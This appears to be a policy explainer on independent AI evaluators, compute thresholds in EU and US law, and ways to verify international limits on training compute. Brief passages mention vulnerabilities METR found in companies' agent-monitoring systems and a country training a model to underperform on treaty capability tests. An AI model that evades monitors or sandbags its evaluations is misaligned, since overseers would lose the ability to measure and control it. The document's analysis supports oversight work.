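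Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in the most detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can use at least one model that OpenAI has not released and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

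Transluce says this access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz still thought the programme was good news because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

None of the four projects is designed to check what a model cost or how much compute it took. METR may still be able to estimate part of the compute, because its access to the reinforcement learning run includes checkpoints and the answers the model wrote during training.

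### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR doesn't accept payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies let it use their models for free. Donors fund METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

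Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate or hold equity in it. Accenture has other clients, but it would still lose business if the relationship went badly.

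Evaluators can have a conflict of interest even if the company doesn't pay them. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team at OpenAI and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

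Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR could meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. He also says that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The staffing figures partly support him, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks amount to about half a year of one person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

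However, METR has found faults in what companies showed it. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey. METR has also found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Evaluators couldn't have found these by testing a public model. Until governments require companies to give evaluators inside access, a company's invitation is the only practical way to get it.

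The stronger objection is that evaluators see only what the company shows them. METR's public criticism is evidence that its judgement is independent, but METR may still not have received everything relevant.

The dispute over the METR report shows how far a company can control who sees evidence about it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK Parliament's business and science committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy. Anthropic declined because publication could help other developers. Byrne replied on 4 December that the committee could read it in confidence, and asked for a copy within a week (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding the evidence from a legislature that agrees to keep it confidential than for not publishing it.

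### AVERI's levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the paper had 47 co-authors.

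The lowest level, AAL-1, is an audit of limited length with limited access to private information, much like the better outside evaluations of recent years. AAL-2 and AAL-3 require progressively more access and evidence. At AAL-4, auditors check the company continuously and use methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

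An auditor at a low level could compare a reported compute total with the training log and find an honest mistake. Showing that a company had not hidden a second run would require an audit that can withstand deception. The OpenAI pilots fall far short of that, because they last weeks or months and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

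A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the training compute and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Officials generally have to keep the documents confidential, so the law doesn't give the public a figure to check.

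The Act counts compute across all activities meant to improve a model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data (text written by a model). This total is broader than most published figures, which usually cover a single training run.

In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on how to calculate the total. A developer can use the operation count or the hardware count, and should make the first estimate before a large pre-training run starts. Any method is acceptable if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

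The AI Office can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include logs and invoices. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

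### How a small error decides the outcome

Suppose a developer reports about 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens, the same figures as for Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The estimate is 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and small changes move it across the threshold:

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 48.0 billion active parameters, 35 trillion tokens | 1.008 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
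| 47.5 billion active parameters, which also rounds to 48 billion | 0.998 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 48.0 billion active parameters, 34 trillion tokens | 0.979 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 47.5 billion, plus the generation of 1 trillion synthetic tokens | 1.007 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 47.5 billion, plus 9% for attention, as in Llama 3.1 | 1.087 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The fourth row assumes that the same model wrote the synthetic text, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. In this example, rounding the parameter count is enough to change the answer.

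The Commission's 30% margin is much wider than any of these changes. If a developer reports 1.0 × 10²⁵, the true total may be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. The margin leaves the answer open for every reported figure between 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵:

- lower limit = 10²⁵ ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77 × 10²⁵
- upper limit = 10²⁵ ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 × 10²⁵

A developer that knows it has crossed the 10²⁵ threshold can't deduct the 30% error margin to get back under it. But a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ could report 0.95 × 10²⁵ and still be within that margin. Proving that it chose convenient assumptions on purpose would require its internal records.

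Outsiders are even less certain. Epoch AI aims for its most reliable estimates to be within a factor of three, so an estimate between 0.33 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ leaves unclear which side of the line a model is on. DeepSeek's V3 is at the bottom of that range, and Llama 3.1 405B is just above the top.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A model estimated at 1.0 × 10²⁵ is at a tenth of that threshold. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Unlike the EU's count, it doesn't expressly include generating synthetic data, so the same model can have different totals under the two laws.

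SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish the total, and it sets no method or margin of error for calculating it. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release one. Those with annual revenue over $500 million have further duties:

- They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
- Their release reports must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
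- They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

All developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false claim about a model's price or its mathematics score would not normally fall under that ban. Companies can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

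New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally had a different test based partly on the cost of training. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue limit. The New York act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require developers to publish their compute either.

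Illinois has gone further on audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with revenue over $500 million to have their compliance independently audited from 2028 and to publish summaries, according to MINT Research. AVERI endorsed the bill. Developers will commission the audits themselves, and the audits won't necessarily cover training compute or benchmark scores. In the EU, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must already give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

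### Federal policy

Federal policy on evaluators was still mostly voluntary in late 2026. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord.

If Congress replaced these pledges with legal requirements, it would have to decide whether evaluators should need a licence. Licensing would let the government set standards of competence and independence, and exclude evaluators that protect their clients. It could also delay evaluations, because few organisations have the necessary expertise.

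## Verifying compute between governments that do not trust each other

A government can enforce a compute threshold on its own companies with inspections and fines, but it has no such power over a rival country. If the United States and China agreed to ban very large training runs, or to declare them to each other, each would want evidence that the other was complying, because a country that held back alone could fall behind.

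The most convincing evidence would be the training logs, code, data and finished model, but handing these over would give a rival country the model's parameters and training methods. Inspectors therefore need a way to check whether a country is complying while learning very little else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the sensitive checks in a computing centre that both sides secure. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they know that the tests run properly. The inspected country guards the building and monitors everything that leaves it. Large amounts of data can go in, but only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

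### Declared and undeclared work

Inspectors have to confirm that a country has described its declared work accurately. The country might declare a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that took twice as much, or declare one model and train another. Inspectors also have to show that no large undeclared work exists at known or hidden data centres. Nuclear inspectors likewise check that a country's declarations are both correct and complete.

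A country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so perfect verification of declared training is of little use if the country can do the forbidden training in a building other governments don't know about.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting looks for undeclared work at known data centres. It has four steps:

1. Count the chips and make sure that none leave.
2. Calculate how much computing they could do in a given period, or measure how much they did.
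3. Verify the declared uses and subtract them.
4. Compare the remainder with the smallest forbidden run.

Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and inspectors count 20,000 H100s at one site. In 90 days at their 16-bit peak speed, these chips could do:

- 20,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is enough for 15 forbidden runs, but no cluster runs at peak speed for 90 days. Suppose power meters indicate that the chips did 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The country declares a training run of 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another 1.0 × 10²⁵ for serving customers, and the inspectors verify both. That leaves 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, enough for two forbidden runs.

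The country may still be innocent. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again during the backward pass. The usual formula for training compute leaves out these repeated calculations, but the chips use electricity for them anyway. Repeating the whole forward pass once raises the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token to 8, which is 1.33 times the declared amount. If repeats of all kinds raised it to 1.5 times, the result would change completely:

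| | No repeated calculations | Training does 1.5 times the declared FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Work the chips did | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Declared training | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Serving customers | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Remainder | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Room for a forbidden run? | Yes | No |

A country could also use this correction to cheat. If it claimed a ratio of 1.5 but repeated nothing, it could hide 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a forbidden run needs. Inspectors therefore have to check the ratio, or the agreement has to cap it. Banning repeated calculations would be the simplest rule, but Baker and colleagues warn that it would make training substantially less efficient.

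The meters have to be accurate too. If the total of 6.0 × 10²⁵ could be off by 10%, the remainder in the last column could be as high as 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the inspectors could not rule out a forbidden run. At a site ten times as large, an error of 1% would cause the same problem.

Inspectors who can't measure the work directly could count GPU-hours, but if they assumed that the declared work ran efficiently, they would often wrongly suspect honest countries. A reinforcement learning run with utilisation as low as R1-Zero's would use far more GPU-hours than its declared FLOP would seem to require.

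A country could also spread a forbidden run over several sites or periods. The remainder of 0.5 × 10²⁵ is too small for such a run, but two would be enough, so inspectors have to add up the remainders across the whole country.

### The main technical proposals

| Method | What it could show | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples of training | The declared training produced the declared model | Saved checkpoints, data and code, and computers both sides trust | A carefully faked record might pass |
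| Signed records | Which work produced a model, and how much | Chips with secret keys that nobody can extract | Chip security has often failed |
| Secure processors | The same, and that chips follow agreed rules | A tamper-proof enclosure around the chips | One flaw in the design could defeat it everywhere |
| Network limits | The chips can't take part in a large training run | Inspectors who can check the cables | New training methods need less communication |
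| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Meters that the country can't tamper with | Large margins of error |

#### Re-running samples of training

Baker and colleagues trace this method to a 2021 proposal by Jia and colleagues called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the data and code. Inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them and see whether they get nearly the same result.

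A small sample can be enough. If a share *p* of the segments are false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one is:

- chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 10% of the segments are false, 30 checks will expose the fraud 96% of the time. For a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP split into 1,000 equal segments, that means repeating 3% of the training, which would take 1,000 H100s about 26 days at 40% utilisation.

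Random checks are much worse at finding a single false segment. A record that joins two genuine runs is false only at the join, and checking 30 of 1,000 segments at random would miss the join 97% of the time. A quick test of every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters, might find it. Researchers have tested such defences in only a few experiments. One of the best defences, putting the training data in a random order that the developer can't choose, doesn't work when the model generates its own data during reinforcement learning.

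The inspectors also need a computing centre that both countries trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order".

#### Signed records

Inspectors could rely on the chips' own records of the work instead of repeating it. Each chip would hold a secret key. After a piece of work, it would use the key to sign a record of the data it received, the program it ran, the number of operations it did and the output it produced. It would then send the record with the output to the next chip, which would add its own record.

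The records have to identify each piece of work so that inspectors don't count it twice. Suppose two chips continue from the same intermediate result, which took 10 units of computing, and each does 5 more. Each final result then took 15 units, and adding the two gives 30, but the total work was only 20 units because both results share the first 10.

A country could withhold the record of a forbidden run. To prevent this, the chips could number their records using a counter that nobody can reset, or inspectors could use compute accounting to look for missing work.

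A limited version of signed records already exists as open-source software, and some AI chips have the kind of security features it needs. But those features may not withstand an attack by a government. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technology of this kind. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

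#### Secure processors

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose moving the security to a separate processor. This processor would sit in a sealed enclosure with one or more AI chips, and all data entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chips.

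These processors could combine their signed records into a single statement, for example that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. They could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that reaches the limit. Enforcement makes the system more powerful but harder to accept, because whoever controls the rules could switch off a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules could require several states' approval.

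Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of such a mechanism in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. This longer estimate covers building the technology into new chips and waiting for them to replace the old ones. Ansari classes counting operations in hardware as a research problem and notes that nobody has demonstrated a working prototype.

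The extra hardware would take up little space. A different design described by Ansari spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the AI chip, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The hardware would be difficult to secure against a government that owns the chip and can spend years attacking it.

#### Network limits

Scher and Thiergart give the example of dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips. The chips in each group would have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. Each group could still serve customers, because text requires little bandwidth.

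Training across several groups would be impractical. If a group of H100s generates 100,000 tokens a second and sends 200 bytes for each, its outside connection needs to carry only 20 million bytes a second. Training a model the size of V3 in the usual way would require the groups to exchange a number for each of its 671 billion parameters after every step. At that rate, with two bytes per number, each exchange would take more than 18 hours, and a large run has many thousands of steps. A single group at 40% utilisation would need over six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

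Limiting how much chips communicate would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But researchers are developing ways to train models with much less communication, which would require stricter limits. The limits also do little to stop chips from generating answers for reinforcement learning, because this looks much like serving customers.

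Inspectors could also record what crosses the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the country keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the country has to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. By the formula above, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records even if only 0.1% of the records were false.

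The device splits the light in the optical cables so that both countries can observe the same signal, and neither has to trust a processor made by the other. It would make the results of secret training hard to send out, but would not prevent the training itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device, but expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

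#### Power meters and other sensors

Power use is easy to measure but hard to convert into FLOP. Chips use different amounts of energy for the same number of operations, depending on their temperature, the number format and how much data they move. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from readings such as power and network traffic, but only in data centres where nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari found no systematic test of what happens when someone tries.

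In 2026, a researcher tested this on a very small scale, using a machine with two V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The researcher wrote software to estimate the FLOP in a training run from the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was and how much data passed between them. The runs covered 88 combinations of settings, such as model size and text length. The researcher calibrated the software on a random two thirds of the combinations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 200 times.

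| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Simple formula, all three readings | 15.1% |
| Simple formula, power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network, all three readings | 10.4% |

The simple formula worked better without the memory and traffic readings. This is encouraging because power meters are much easier to install than devices that monitor the connections between chips.

The researcher then disguised some runs to make them look smaller. The most effective disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP appear to be right at a limit of 10²⁵. The neural network had been the most accurate on ordinary runs but was the easiest to fool. The researcher designed both the software and the disguises, and so knew more about the software than a real cheat might, but a government could put far more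 work into its disguises.

The experiment used only two V100s, while a data centre can have tens of thousands of newer chips. The V100s processed random tokens instead of training a useful model, and nobody tested whether the disguised settings would work in real training. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, which the researcher assumed nobody had tampered with, so inspectors would need separate meters. In the worked example, even an error of 10% was too large to rule out a forbidden run.

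### Hidden data centres

These methods apply only to chips that inspectors have found. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail. Satellite images can usually reveal a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, mainly from its cooling equipment, but smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could deliberately conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

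How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with outright bans on runs above a certain size, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a hidden site would reach them in roughly these times:

| Limit | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
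| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be almost impossible to enforce by looking for data centers, because a country could break it in a month at a site too small to find. To break a ban set at 10²⁷ FLOP, a country would have to hide close to 100,000 chips for most of a year.

Inspectors could also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI had identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that many of the others could be traced too, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

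### Could governments do this soon?

Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon". They mainly argue that access can often replace technology. If a government lets inspectors into its data centres, they can count chips, install cameras and check network cables without waiting for new hardware.

Inspectors can also talk to the staff. Meta credited 529 people with contributing to Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A government would find it hard to keep a secret among so many people, though it could use a small, loyal group instead. Fewer people may need to know as AI does more of the research.

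Baker and colleagues say that no single method has to be perfect. They describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance, three based on hardware and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. That calculation assumes the methods fail independently, but a government that controls access to a site could weaken several of them at once.

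The case against such verification is that most of the technology doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart themselves say the vast majority of the methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the hardware-based methods until there is substantial progress. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least developed, and that building and deploying them may take about as long as chip manufacturing stays concentrated enough to control. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, so the limit on training compute would have to keep falling, and hidden sites would become more dangerous.

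These views are closer than they sound, because the optimistic case assumes that both governments will accept inspectors. If they do, a high limit looks much more practical than a low one. But a country with 5 million H100s, used as heavily as those in the worked example, would do 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, and a 10% error in that total would be larger than a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Network limits would help, because small amounts of unexplained computing at hundreds of sites are much less dangerous if the sites can't train a model together. No country has tried any of this at scale, and without access for inspectors even a high limit would depend mostly on intelligence agencies.

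### The US–China talks

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They discussed AI again in November, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

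*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. Neither appears to have published terms for verifying it. Compute accounting would not help much, because a chip does the same calculations whether or not a person approves the result.

An agreement on training compute looks further off. The two presidents approached the subject differently that month, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

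### Verifying what a model can do

Governments mostly care about compute because they expect models trained with more of it to be more capable and therefore more dangerous. But a model trained with less compute is sometimes more capable. A limit set between the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 and that of Llama 3 70B would have banned Llama, the weaker model, and allowed V3. Testing what a model can do would avoid this mistake and make an agreement less dependent on how efficiently each country trains its models.

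Scher and Thiergart describe how two countries could test a model without sharing it. The test would run on chips that accept only a program both sides have approved, and neither side could see the other's data. Inspectors would also check that the tested parameters matched those in the model the country actually used. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined. Existing chips may not be secure enough for tests between rival governments.

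The tests are a bigger problem. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but under a treaty they would want low ones. A country could train its model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. It could also give inspectors an unsuitable scaffold or too small a token budget. And inspectors can only test for the dangerous abilities they have thought of.

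Inspectors can test the capabilities only of models they know exist, so countries would still have to account for their chips to show that they had declared every large model.
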